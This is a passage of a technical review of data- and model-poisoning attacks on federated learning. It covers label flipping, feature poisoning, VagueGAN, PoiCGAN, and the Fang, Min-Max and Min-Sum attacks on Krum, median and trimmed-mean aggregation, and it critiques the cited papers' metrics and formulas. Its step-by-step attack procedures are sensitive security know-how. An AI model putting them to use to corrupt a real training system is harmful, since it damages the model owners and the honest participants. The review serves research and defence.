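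The label-flipping result in the FedZZ experiment is surprising. One malicious client in 40 lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than 11 points, and raising the malicious share to 30% lowered it by less than six more. In the experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues, one client in 50 caused no measurable loss even in the class it attacked, although it relabelled only that class. Part of the difference may arise because the clients' data differed in the FedZZ experiment and the malicious client seems to have taken part in every round, so the model had no chance to recover.

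These differences may not be enough to explain a loss of 11 points. Label flipping leaves the images unchanged, so the extreme colour values that could have strengthened M-SimBA can't be the cause. Something else in the setup, such as a malicious client with an unusually large share of the data, may have made the model sensitive to any malicious client. In that case, the experiment exaggerates the damage from both attacks, and M-SimBA's lead over label flipping might not hold in other systems.

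## Data poisoning by changing input features

A malicious client can also poison its data by changing the inputs, as in the attack with M-SimBA. Other attacks edit the few features that matter most for a prediction, or replace the client's data with imitations produced by a generator. Most of these attacks leave the labels unchanged.

The attacker changes input features to teach the model a wrong relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a network traffic classifier learns from 1,000 connections, 950 of them short and benign and 50 long and malicious. If the attacker lengthens 51 of the benign connections, most long connections in the data are benign, and a model that relies on length will classify malicious connections as benign. Shortening malicious connections instead achieves almost nothing until all 50 are changed, because most short connections are still benign and every remaining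 long one is still malicious.

Normal-looking labels help the attacker less in federated learning than elsewhere, because the server never sees the labels. They help mainly when someone at the client checks the data, or when the attacker can supply inputs but an honest person labels them.

### Feature poisoning by importance ranking

In the 2024 preprint *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues tested feature poisoning on classifiers that separate benign from malicious network traffic. They used about a million records from each of two public collections, CIC and UNSW. Two clients, one of them malicious, each held half of the training data, and the server used FedAvg.

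1. The attacker trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the traffic data.
2. It shuffles the values in one column at a time and measures how much worse the predictions become. The column that matters most ranks first.
3. In a chosen percentage of its rows, it overwrites the value in the top column with a random value taken from that column. The labels stay the same.
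4. The client trains normally on the result and sends its update.

The top column was the first one in CIC and the second in UNSW. The preprint identifies them only by position, so a reader can't tell what property of the traffic the attacker would have to change. The attacker alters benign rows in the preprint's text but malicious rows in its pseudocode. As the example above shows, this difference could determine whether the attack does any harm.

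Nowroozi and colleagues call their setting white-box because they had access to both the data and the model. But the attack uses only labelled traffic data. It doesn't need the global model's parameters or predictions, the aggregation rule, or the other client's data. The attacker uses the random forest only to rank columns, so it isn't a surrogate in the usual sense. In the 2022 classification of attackers, this attacker is a nobox, offline data poisoner.

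### What "attack success" means in the preprint

The table shows results on CIC for six of the ten amounts of poison. Without an attack, accuracy was 96.8%.

| Rows poisoned at one client | Label flipping: accuracy | Label flipping: "success" | Feature poisoning: accuracy | Feature poisoning: "success" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| 2% | 5.4% | 94.6% | 26.9% | 28.1% |
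| 3% | 96.8% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 4% | 94.9% | 5.4% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 87.2% | 74.3% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 96.8% | 96.7% |

At the other four amounts (5%, 7%, 10% and 15%), accuracy under feature poisoning was below 35%.

Nowroozi and colleagues count an attack as successful if accuracy and the success rate are both at least 40%, because an attack that ruins accuracy would be noticed. They conclude that label flipping fails and that feature poisoning can deceive the server. This conclusion depends on their definition of success, which differs between the two attacks.

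For label flipping, they reverse all the labels in the test data and measure the model's accuracy on it. With two classes, this is 100% minus the ordinary accuracy, as the table shows apart from small discrepancies. Label flipping could therefore pass the test only if accuracy fell between 40% and 60%, which did not happen in any of the 20 runs on the two datasets.

The feature-poisoning attack replaces the value in the top column of every benign test record with the average malicious value, and that of every malicious test record with the average benign value. The paper doesn't specify whether a correct or an incorrect prediction on these altered records counts as a success.

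If the success rate counts correct predictions, 96.3% means that altering the column hardly changes the model's predictions, and the attack has failed. If it counts wrong predictions, swapping one column reverses nearly every answer, so the model relies almost entirely on that column. But an unpoisoned model might rely on it just as much, since the attacker chose the column for its importance. The preprint gives no success rate for an unpoisoned model, so neither reading shows that the poison had any effect.

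A hidden attack would leave ordinary accuracy high and cause errors that the clean model doesn't make. High accuracy together with this kind of "success" is at least as consistent with an attack too weak to matter as with a hidden one.

### Models that had barely learned

The clients' final losses suggest a more basic problem, which is that the models learned little even without an attack. These losses were 0.641 on CIC and 0.679 on UNSW, only slightly below the cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2\approx0.693$ for a two-class model that gives each class a probability of 50%. A loss of 0.641 corresponds to a probability of about 0.53 for the correct class.

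How can such a model be 96.8% accurate? The likely explanation is that about 96.8% of the CIC test records belong to one class, and that the model slightly favours that class for every record. The same accuracy, 96.8%, appears again with 3% of labels flipped and with 25% of rows feature-poisoned. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy was 3.2%, exactly what a model would score if it always chose the other class. A model that had learned nothing except how common each class is would have a loss of

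$$-(0.968\ln0.968+0.032\ln0.032)\approx0.14$$

so the clean model had not learned even that.

When both probabilities are so close to 50%, a tiny shift can reverse almost every prediction. With 1% of labels flipped, the losses rose to about 0.735, which corresponds to a probability of 0.48 for the correct class, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. The preprint lists losses for 35 clean, label-flipping and feature-poisoning runs across both datasets. Accuracy is above 50% in every run whose average client loss is below 0.693, and below 50% in all the others.

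The amount of poison has no clear relation to accuracy. On UNSW, eight of the ten feature-poisoned models were more accurate than the clean one. The learning rate was also random, and the preprint gives only one result for each amount of poison. The gap at 1% poison, between 96% accuracy for feature poisoning and 4% for label flipping, is therefore probably due to chance in training rather than a difference between the attacks.

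The amount of poisoned data was also very small. One percent of one client's rows is about 4,200 of the 839,000 training rows. If the attack changes only malicious rows, as in the pseudocode, and these are the rare class, the attacker altered only about 130 values. That would be unlikely to have a noticeable effect on a properly trained model.

### The journal version

The journal version of *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes ten clients, one of them malicious. If the clients hold equal shares of the data, poisoning 1% of the malicious client's rows affects 0.1% of all the training data, compared with 0.5% in the preprint.

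All 35 server accuracies in the journal version for clean training, label flipping and feature poisoning are identical to the preprint's to four decimal places. In 29 of the 35 runs, the average loss listed for the ten clients also matches the average of the two clients' losses in the preprint. Training again with ten clients and a random learning rate would be very unlikely to reproduce even one of these figures exactly, so the journal version's results almost certainly come from the two-client runs, not from a second experiment that confirms them.

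The preprint reports that feature poisoning missed its own threshold at six of ten poisoning amounts on CIC and one of ten on UNSW. The journal version lists only the amounts that passed and concludes that feature poisoning keeps accuracy high.

Nowroozi and colleagues also add a defence that trains the server's model on random subsets of features. They report that it results in high accuracy and a low success rate. A low rate is good only if success means wrong predictions on the altered records, which supports the second reading of their measure. They still don't give the rate for an unpoisoned, undefended model.

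### VagueGAN

The journal version's other addition is VagueGAN, an attack that Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) presented in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, and the discriminator estimates whether an example is real. Training normally makes the generator's output more realistic, but in VagueGAN the attacker wants examples that are roughly realistic but noisy.

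Before federated training begins, the attacker trains VagueGAN on the malicious client's own data, then replaces each real example with a generated one that has the same label. The attack needs no surrogate model and no access to the global model, although Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the client. An earlier attack, PoisonGAN, needs the global model because the attacker uses it as the starting point for the discriminator. Attackers who control several clients can also pool the clients' data and train one VagueGAN for all of them.

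To keep the output imperfect, Sun and colleagues add a "suppression factor" $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, to the usual GAN objective:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x[\log((1+\kappa)D(x))]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-(1+\kappa)D(G(z)))]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate that $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the example that the generator makes from random numbers $z$. Setting $\kappa=0$ gives an ordinary GAN. They derive that the generated distribution $p_g$ and the real one $p_d$ end up related by

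$$p_g(x)=\frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,p_d(x)$$

This can't be right. With the recommended $\kappa=0.2$, every example would be two-thirds as probable as in the real data, but the probabilities in each distribution must add up to 1. If $u=(1+\kappa)D$, the objective becomes that of an ordinary GAN with $u$ as the discriminator, and the best generator still copies the real data exactly. In theory, then, $\kappa$ only rescales the discriminator's output.

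The attack may still work, because the factor can affect training that stops early, and Sun and colleagues recommend stopping after 400 to 600 passes through the data. They argue that stopping an ordinary GAN early produces blur without the harmful noise, so a fair test would compare their GAN with an ordinary one after the same number of passes.

Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between damage, measured as the global model's loss of accuracy, and stealth. To measure stealth, they reduce each client's model to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the models differ most. They then take the inverse of the distance between the average honest model and the average malicious one. Noisier data does more damage but moves the malicious models further from the honest ones. Because a client using VagueGAN trains on similar generated data every round,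 its successive models differ less from each other than an honest client's do. Sun and colleagues base their defence on this weakness.

Nowroozi and colleagues used VagueGAN on only 1% to 5% of one client's data. They report accuracies of 12% to 29% on CIC and 18% to 31% on UNSW, with success rates of 78% to 99%. They conclude that a server would easily recognise the attack. These figures contradict their abstract, which groups VagueGAN with label flipping as attacks that "do not significantly affect server accuracy".

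The VagueGAN results are hard to believe as a measure of damage. Poisoning 0.1% of all the training data supposedly cut accuracy on CIC from 97% to 20%, and the attack's success rate fell as more data was poisoned. The client losses were again close to 0.693, so these models had probably learned very little too. We can learn little from these results about how VagueGAN performs on the images Sun and colleagues designed it for.

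### Small changes to selected features

Before Nowroozi and colleagues, Liu, Liu and Yang (2023) proposed changing only the important features of a client's data, so that the attack stays effective but is harder to notice. Their paper, *Poisoning Attack based on Data Feature Selection in Federated Learning*, is listed on the website of the Science of Security Virtual Organization. According to the abstract, the attack can bypass general defences, but there are no success rates or names of defences in the abstract, and no explanation of how the attacker ranks the features. The attacker would need only local data for a ranking like the random forest's, but would need the global model or a surrogate for one based on the model's gradients.

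*Clean label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* describes an attack that makes small changes to correctly labelled images. The attacker compares the gradient from normal training with one that would move the model toward the attacker's goal. If the two point the same way, normal training on the altered image also moves the model toward that goal. To compute these gradients, the attacker needs the current model or a good surrogate. The attacker must also follow the training, because the attack takes place when the model is about to converge.

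The paper reports that poisoning 1% of the data is enough for the attack to succeed with high probability, and that the attack bypasses Byzantine-robust aggregation. Its two measures of how much the images change are hard to reconcile. An average peak signal-to-noise ratio above 60 means a typical pixel changes by less than a thousandth of the brightness range, or about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. But the average structural similarity is only about 0.93 (identical images score 1), which suggests a much larger change.

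### PoiCGAN

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) changes features and labels together. The attack is targeted, with one source class and one target class, such as two types of steel defect. It uses a conditional GAN, in which the generator and discriminator both receive a label as an additional input.

1. The attacker takes real images from the malicious client and gives those of the source class the target label. The other images keep their correct labels.
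2. The generator makes artificial images from random numbers and the target label.
3. The attacker trains the discriminator to accept the real images with the labels from step 1 and to reject the artificial ones.
4. It trains the generator to produce images that the discriminator accepts.
5. After about 200 repetitions, the client trains on generated images that resemble the source class but carry the target label.

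The published formulas pose two problems for anyone reproducing the method. Minimising the generator's loss, $-\log(1-D)$, would push $D$ towards 0, so the generator would learn to make images that the discriminator rejects. The program presumably used the standard $-\log D$. The discriminator is also given real target-class images with the target label, so the generator could fool it by imitating either class. Correctly labelled target-class images would be useless to the attacker. Since the published samples come to resemble the source class, the program may have omitted the target-class images.

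Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's parameters, the aggregation rule and any defence, but the generator needs only local images. An optional step multiplies the update before the client sends it. This requires control of the update and makes the attack a hybrid, but the main experiments omit it. The attacker must still choose how long to train the generator. The researchers chose 200 repetitions by comparing the resulting global models, whereas a real attacker would have to guess or experiment on a surrogate.

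The experiments used three industrial image datasets: power-line faults (InsPLAD), steel defects (NEU-CLS) and surface textures (Kylberg). Of the 20 clients, 40% were malicious, and the server chose ten clients per round. Poisoning began in round 50 of 200, and from then on the malicious clients trained only on generated images. Here the success rate is the share of source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class. This is a much better measure than the one used for network traffic, because a clean model should rarely make that mistake and accuracy on the other classes can stay high while the attack succeeds.

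Without a defence, PoiCGAN's success rate averaged 83.97%, 15.57 to 30.8 points above those of three other attacks. The abstract wrongly gives 83.97% as the improvement over those attacks. Average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.13%.

One of the three rival attacks was Tolpegin and colleagues' source-to-target label flipping. It is odd that artificial images work better than real ones with the same wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that the attack's success rose and then fell as the generator improved. They attribute the fall to very realistic images turning the attack into label flipping, which conflicts with what the model learns from honest clients. But any successful attack has to overcome that conflict, because it aims to make the model misclassify real source-class images.

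The labels might explain the difference. Every example on a PoiCGAN client has the target label, so local training pushes the model towards that class whatever the image shows. In the original label-flipping attack, the client also keeps correctly labelled images of other classes. A fairer comparison would train the label-flipping clients only on relabelled source-class images. If they did as well as PoiCGAN, the generator would be unnecessary.

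Liu and colleagues also tested each attack against one defence per dataset. Besides Krum, they used RLR, which adjusts the server's learning rate when clients' updates look abnormal, and FLAME, which groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. TMP and ADA are model-poisoning attacks.

| Dataset and defence | Label flipping | TMP | ADA | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsPLAD, FLAME | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% | 56.5% |
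| NEU-CLS, RLR | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Kylberg, Krum | 15.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |

PoiCGAN did best in every row, but the percentages come from very few images. Those for InsPLAD match 2, 3 and 13 out of 23, the number of test images for one type of rust fault. With so few images, the true rate behind a measured 56.5% could easily be anywhere from about 37% to 74%. NEU-CLS should have 90 test images per class, but 25% and 55% of 90 aren't whole numbers, so its success rates must come from a different set of images than the paper describes.

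The Krum result is also less impressive if four of the ten clients in a round are malicious, because Krum's guarantee then requires more than $2\times4+2=10$ clients and doesn't apply. On NEU-CLS, PoiCGAN was not very stealthy. Accuracy under RLR was 77.3%, compared with 88.0% under label flipping and 94.4% in clean training, and a server with its own test images would notice the drop.

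## Model poisoning with knowledge of other clients or of the aggregation rule

A client that controls its update can send numbers that no training data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x,y)$, which returns the larger of two numbers and is common in neural networks. Its derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but a model poisoner can send an update as if the derivative were 50 or −3. A network multiplies this derivative by many others, so the example shows that training data limits an update but not how tight that limit is.

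Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, compared poisoning clients' data with manipulating their updates. They split 6,000 images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and trained a single-layer classifier. For data poisoning, the attacker knew every client's data and computed 240 poisoned images, which took ten days on a graphics processor. When the server took a plain mean of the updates, these images raised the share of misclassified test images from 10% to 15%. Manipulated updates from the same number of clients raised it to 54% when the attacker knew only its own clients' data and models, and to 69% when it knew everyone's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to data poisoning, because the 20 malicious clients held about 1,200 images and the attacker could have corrupted all of them.

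### Scaling an update

If the server takes a plain mean of the updates, the attacker only has to make its own update large enough to outweigh the others. Suppose 25 equally weighted clients take part in a round, and the 24 honest ones each raise a parameter by 0.1. To lower the parameter, the malicious client submits −0.1 multiplied by some factor.

| Factor | Malicious client sends | Mean change |
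|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.092 |
| 24 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | −0.304 |
| $10^{20}$ | $-10^{19}$ | $-4\times10^{17}$ |

A factor of 24 cancels the updates of all the honest clients, and a larger factor reverses them. The attacker needs to know that the server averages updates and roughly how many clients take part, but it can do without the number of clients if it chooses an enormous factor. Shejwalkar and colleagues used $10^{20}$. This advantage disappears if the server limits the length of each update. With a limit of 0.1 in the example, the malicious client can do no more than in the first row.

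The measured damage from such updates looks small. In their results, Shejwalkar and colleagues report a loss of about 2 percentage points for FEMNIST when 0.01% of clients are malicious, although figures in their introduction imply a loss of 10. One reason, as with label flipping, is that the server rarely picks a malicious client.

Another is that the researchers again count only the best accuracy reached in any round, although they note that a single malicious update under plain averaging prevents all further learning. The experiment had 34,000 clients, so 0.01% of them is about three. If the server picks 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, it has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of the three. The final model should therefore be useless in most runs, even though an earlier version was nearly as good as an unpoisoned one.

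### The Fang attack on Krum

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all stop a huge update, so the attacker has to find a harmful one that the rule will let through. Fang and colleagues start by working out which way each parameter would move without an attack. They record +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall in a vector $s$, and try to push the global model as far as possible the other way:

$$\max\; s^\top(w-w')$$

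Here $w$ is the global model the server would compute from honest updates, and $w'$ is the one it computes under attack. The attacker solves this problem separately in each round, whereas *PoisonedFL* (2024) keeps its malicious updates consistent over many rounds.

An attacker who knows every client's update attacks Krum as follows.

1. It takes the current global model $w_t$ and moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$ in the wrong direction, which gives $w_t-\lambda s$.
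2. One malicious client will send this model. The others will send almost identical copies, with small differences so that the server doesn't notice exact duplicates.
3. The attacker runs Krum on its own computer with these models and the honest ones, starting from an upper limit for $\lambda$.
4. If Krum picks an honest model, the attacker halves $\lambda$ and tries again, until Krum picks a malicious one.

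The copies make the attack strong. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each model by the sum of its squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For a malicious model, 19 of those neighbours are copies that add almost nothing to the score, so only the distances to 59 honest models matter. If all honest models were equally far from each other, a malicious model could be about $\sqrt{78/59}\approx1.15$ times as far from them as they are from each other and still tie. Because Krum keeps only one model, a malicious model that it selects replaces the whole global model for that round.

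An attacker who sees only its own clients can't run this test on the real set of models. Instead, it first trains those clients honestly and estimates $s$ from the average of their models. It then runs the test using these honest models in place of all clients' models, adding copies of the malicious model until Krum picks it.

### The Fang attack on the trimmed mean and the median

Against the trimmed mean, the attacker treats each parameter separately. All malicious clients send values just below the lowest honest value if honest training would raise the parameter, or just above the highest honest value if it would lower the parameter.

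Suppose three honest clients send 1, 2 and 3, a malicious client sends 0.9, and the server averages the values after removing the lowest and highest. The server removes 0.9 and 3, so the mean is 1.5 instead of 2. The attack works because the server removes the highest honest value along with the malicious one. Sending −1,000 would give the same result but be easier to detect. The median of the four values is also 1.5, and Fang and colleagues use the same attack against both the trimmed mean and the median.

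Without the honest updates, the attacker has to guess which way training would move each parameter and the lowest or highest value among the honest clients. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter over its own clients' honest models, then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. In one experiment with 100 clients, it guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters on average. The attack pushed the other 24% the way training would have moved them anyway, which helps the honest clients.

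The main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with non-IID data. Cao and Gong (2022) consider it unrealistic for an attacker to compromise a large fraction of genuine clients, so their attack in *MPAF* injects fake ones instead. The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits that the global model misclassified, averaged over 50 runs.

| Model and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Fang attack, own clients known | Fang attack, all clients known |
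|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, Krum | 14 | 13 | 72 | 80 |
| Single layer, trimmed mean | 12 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| Single layer, median | 13 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| Deep network, Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Deep network, trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Deep network, median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

Knowing the honest updates more than doubled the error of the single-layer model under the trimmed mean, but made little difference under Krum. On a set of tissue images, the error under the trimmed mean was 69% with or without that knowledge. The attacks were effective only when at least 10% to 15% of clients were malicious. Malicious clients that sent random values with the same spread as the honest ones did almost no damage on the digits, so the direction of the update is essential.

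Some of the damage to the deep network was temporary. With median aggregation and an attacker who knew only its own clients, the error fell from 28% to 11% when the server kept the most accurate version of the model from any round. With Krum, it fell only from 75% to 69%, so the attack must have prevented the model from ever becoming accurate.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong rule

Fang and colleagues also tailored the attack to one aggregation rule and used it against another. They used the single-layer model and assumed the attacker knew only about its own clients. The table shows the error rates as percentages.

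| | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Attack fitted to Krum | 70 | 15 | 18 |
| Attack fitted to the trimmed mean | 14 | 25 | 20 |

The attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, because every malicious value lies three to four standard deviations from the honest mean. If the parameters vary independently, a malicious model is about two and a half times as far from an honest one as two honest models are from each other, so Krum rejects it. The attack designed for Krum harmed the other two rules somewhat, but much less than it harmed Krum.

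Fang and colleagues count the 20% error under the median as a success against an unknown rule. But their attacks on the median and the trimmed mean are identical, so an attacker who mistakes one rule for the other still uses the right attack. The other three combinations raised the error by 0, 3 and 5 points. An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule therefore runs a considerable risk of achieving little with this method.

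### A harmful direction and a distance

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, propose a more general method, which Shejwalkar (2023), in *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, describes in more detail. Every malicious client sends the same update:

$$m=\bar V+\gamma d$$

Here $\bar V$ is the mean of the honest updates, $d$ is a harmful direction, and $\gamma$ sets how far the malicious update moves from $\bar V$ along $d$. When $\gamma$ is small, the update looks normal because it stays close to the honest mean. An attacker who can't see other clients' updates estimates $\bar V$ from the updates its own clients would send if they were honest.

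The attacker chooses among three directions. The first is opposite to the honest mean, scaled to length 1. The second moves every parameter by the same amount, against the sign of its honest mean. The third moves each parameter in proportion to how much the honest clients' values for it vary, since a large deviation is least conspicuous where they vary most. The best choice depends on the data. Against Krum, the first direction reduced a model trained on shopping data to random guessing but made a model trained on handwritten digits more accurate.

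An attacker that knows the aggregation rule chooses $\gamma$ to suit that rule. For Krum, it looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects the malicious update, and for Multi-Krum, the largest at which the rule selects all the malicious updates. For the trimmed mean, it looks for the $\gamma$ that moves the result furthest from the mean of the honest updates.

The search for $\gamma$ is more precise than the Fang attack's search for $\lambda$. Fang's procedure halves $\lambda$ until Krum accepts it, so the best value could be almost twice as large. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr keep adjusting $\gamma$ up or down in shrinking steps until they find the largest value that works. Their pseudocode for this search contains an error. The first step is a quarter of the starting value and each later step is half the previous one, so $\gamma$ can never fall below half its starting value. A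 first step of half the starting value would fix this.

An attacker can use a $\gamma$ smaller than the largest possible. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) describes untargeted attacks that control how much accuracy the model loses instead of making it useless, because a smaller loss is harder to notice.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can still assume that it rejects updates far from the others. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks based on this assumption. Both choose the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the malicious update within the spread of the honest ones, but they measure that spread differently.

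In Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\lVert m-V_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert$$

Suppose the honest clients send 1, 2 and 3, and the harmful direction is −1. Their mean is 2, so the malicious update is $2-\gamma$. The most distant honest updates, 1 and 3, are 2 apart. The honest update furthest from the malicious one is 3, at a distance of $1+\gamma$. This must not exceed 2, so the largest permitted $\gamma$ is 1 and the malicious client sends 1. The mean of all four updates falls from 2 to

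$$\frac{1+2+3+1}{4}=1.75$$

and no rule could reject the malicious update by its value, because an honest client sent exactly the same one.

Min-Sum limits the sum of the squared distances instead. For the malicious update, this sum may be no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update:

$$\sum_i\lVert m-V_i\rVert^2\le\max_i\sum_j\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

This condition is simpler than it looks. For any vector $v$ and $n$ honest updates,

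$$\sum_j\lVert v-V_j\rVert^2=n\lVert v-\bar V\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert V_j-\bar V\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same on both sides of the condition and cancels, which leaves

$$\lVert m-\bar V\rVert\le\max_i\lVert V_i-\bar V\rVert$$

The malicious update may therefore be as far from the honest mean as the most distant honest update. The attacker can calculate $\gamma$ without a search by dividing that distance by the length of $d$. In the example, the most distant honest updates are 1 away from the mean, so $\gamma$ is again 1.

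Shejwalkar describes Min-Sum as the stricter of the two, but this depends on how the honest updates are arranged. If they are 1, 1 and 4, the mean is again 2, and Min-Max is stricter because it lets the attacker go down only to 1, while Min-Sum allows 0. If the honest updates are $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and the harmful direction is $(0,-1)$, Min-Sum is stricter because it allows a $\gamma$ of only 1, while Min-Max allows $\sqrt3\approx1.73$.

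### Why staying within the spread is enough

The one-dimensional example makes these attacks look mild, but they can do far more harm to a model with many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters. For each of them, the honest updates have a mean of 0.001 and vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 0.01. The honest mean then has a length of

$$0.001\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1$$

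while a typical honest update is about $0.01\times1{,}000=10$ away from it. Most of each honest update is noise, which the server normally averages out.

The attacker may also go a distance of 10 from the mean, but it spends all of that distance on going backwards. Its update is then $1-10=-9$ times the honest mean. If 20% of clients send this, the plain mean of all the updates is

$$0.8\times1+0.2\times(-9)=-1$$

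times the honest mean, so the model moves backwards as fast as it should have moved forwards. Yet the malicious updates are about as far from the honest ones as the honest ones are from each other, roughly 14 in both cases. A rule that judges updates only by these distances has no good reason to reject them. The server could do better by noticing that several clients sent the same update, but the attackers can add a little noise to prevent this.

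### The value of knowing the rule and the honest updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider four attackers, who know both the aggregation rule and the honest updates, only one of them, or neither. All four know the current global model. The first table gives their results for AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The data was IID, and all the clients took part in every round. Each cell shows the percentage points of accuracy lost when the attacker knew the honest updates and when it didn't. In the "fitted" and Fang attacks, the attacker also knows the rule. The Bulyan rule selects updates by applying Krum repeatedly and then takes a kind of trimmed mean of them.

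| CIFAR-10 | Fang | Fitted | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 21.8 / 19.8 | 43.6 / 43.1 | 17.4 / 13.7 | 30.1 / 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.6 / 11.2 | 36.8 / 35.3 | 27.8 / 31.7 | 30.8 / 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 12.3 / 11.8 | 45.6 / 34.6 | 35.5 / 40.6 | 44.5 / 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.8 / 12.9 | 45.8 / 45.0 | 41.6 / 38.7 | 33.5 / 27.9 |
| Median | 12.9 / 12.6 | 40.9 / 39.1 | 34.7 / 34.1 | 39.6 / 39.5 |

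Without an attack, accuracy was 53.5% under Krum and between 65% and 68% under the other rules. The attack tailored to Krum reduced the model's accuracy to about 10%, the level expected from random guessing.

Knowing the honest updates helped the attacker little on this dataset. Without them, the fitted attack lost less than two points, except against Bulyan, where it lost 11. This makes sense because the data was IID, so the attacker's ten clients held a representative sample of everyone's data. Min-Max did slightly better against Multi-Krum and Bulyan when the attacker knew less. Shejwalkar attributes such reversals to chance, since each figure averages only three training runs. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

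The 2021 paper gives two of the Bulyan results, 45.6 and 44.5, as losses caused by attackers who did not know the honest updates. According to the fuller table, those attackers did know them, and the losses without that knowledge were 34.6 for the fitted attack and 41.1 for Min-Sum.

The second table gives the same comparison for FEMNIST, where each of the 3,400 clients holds one person's handwriting and the server picks 60 per round.

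| FEMNIST | Fang | Fitted | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 18.3 / 1.9 | 30.0 / 2.9 | 0.1 / 1.1 | 9.8 / 8.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.5 / 30.8 | 78.8 / 57.1 | 79.5 / 79.5 | 61.7 / 61.4 |
| Bulyan | 38.9 / 35.6 | 41.0 / 40.5 | 20.1 / 18.7 | 40.0 / 30.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.2 / 7.9 | 24.3 / 20.1 | 29.7 / 24.7 | 26.8 / 25.2 |
| Median | 2.7 / 0.8 | 30.2 / 18.2 | 26.7 / 19.8 | 17.1 / 16.6 |

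Here, the fitted attack was 27 points less effective against Krum, 22 against Multi-Krum and 12 against the median when the attacker didn't know the honest updates. This is probably because handwriting differs from person to person, so an attacker can't reliably infer other people's updates from its own clients. Krum is especially sensitive because it either picks a malicious update or ignores all of them.

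Having few malicious clients causes a similar problem. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the server picked only ten of the 50 clients per round, and an average of two were malicious. The fitted attack then reduced accuracy under Krum by 34.0 points when the attacker knew the honest updates and by 15.8 points when it didn't. Under the trimmed mean, the losses were 14.0 and 9.8 points.

The benefit of knowing the aggregation rule is less clear from the tables. On CIFAR-10, an attacker without access to the honest updates gained 13 points against Krum by tailoring its attack to the rule instead of using the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum. The gain was 6 points against the trimmed mean and negligible against the median. Against Bulyan, the tailored attack was worse by 6.5 points, and against Multi-Krum on FEMNIST it was worse by 22.

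These results show that the attacks fitted to the aggregation rule were not the best possible ones. Knowing the rule can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker can still use Min-Max. Moving the model as far as possible in a single round apparently doesn't always do the most damage over the whole of training.

The comparison also overstates how well an attacker can do without knowing the aggregation rule, because it takes the better of two attacks each time, and this attacker wouldn't know which one to choose. Under Krum on CIFAR-10, Min-Sum lowered the model's accuracy by 30 points and Min-Max by only 14, but under the trimmed mean, Min-Max lowered it by 11 points more than Min-Sum.

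In every cell of both tables, the Fang attack did less damage than the fitted attack, although the attacker knows the aggregation rule in both cases. It also did much less damage than Fang and colleagues reported for several of their own datasets. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that the Fang attack works well on the artificial non-IID data used in the original experiments, but poorly on IID data and on data that is very unevenly distributed.

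### Projected gradient ascent

The attacks so far derive their direction from the honest updates, either by reversing them or by measuring how much they vary. Shejwalkar and colleagues later proposed that a client find the direction by running training in reverse, so that it raises the loss instead of lowering it. This gives a direction that is harmful to the current model.

1. The attacker starts from the global model and trains it on its own clients' data, but moves the parameters the opposite way at every step.
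2. It subtracts the global model from the result to get a harmful update.
3. It shortens or lengthens this update to the average length of the honest updates it knows.
4. It multiplies the update by different factors, starting at 1, and simulates the server's aggregation each time.
5. It sends the version that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean.

The name comes from the third step, in which the attacker "projects" the update onto a set length. The next step can lengthen it again, so the final update may be longer than an average honest one. The published pseudocode for the last two steps omits the line that stores the largest distance found so far, so it would return the last factor tried that had any effect, rather than the best one.

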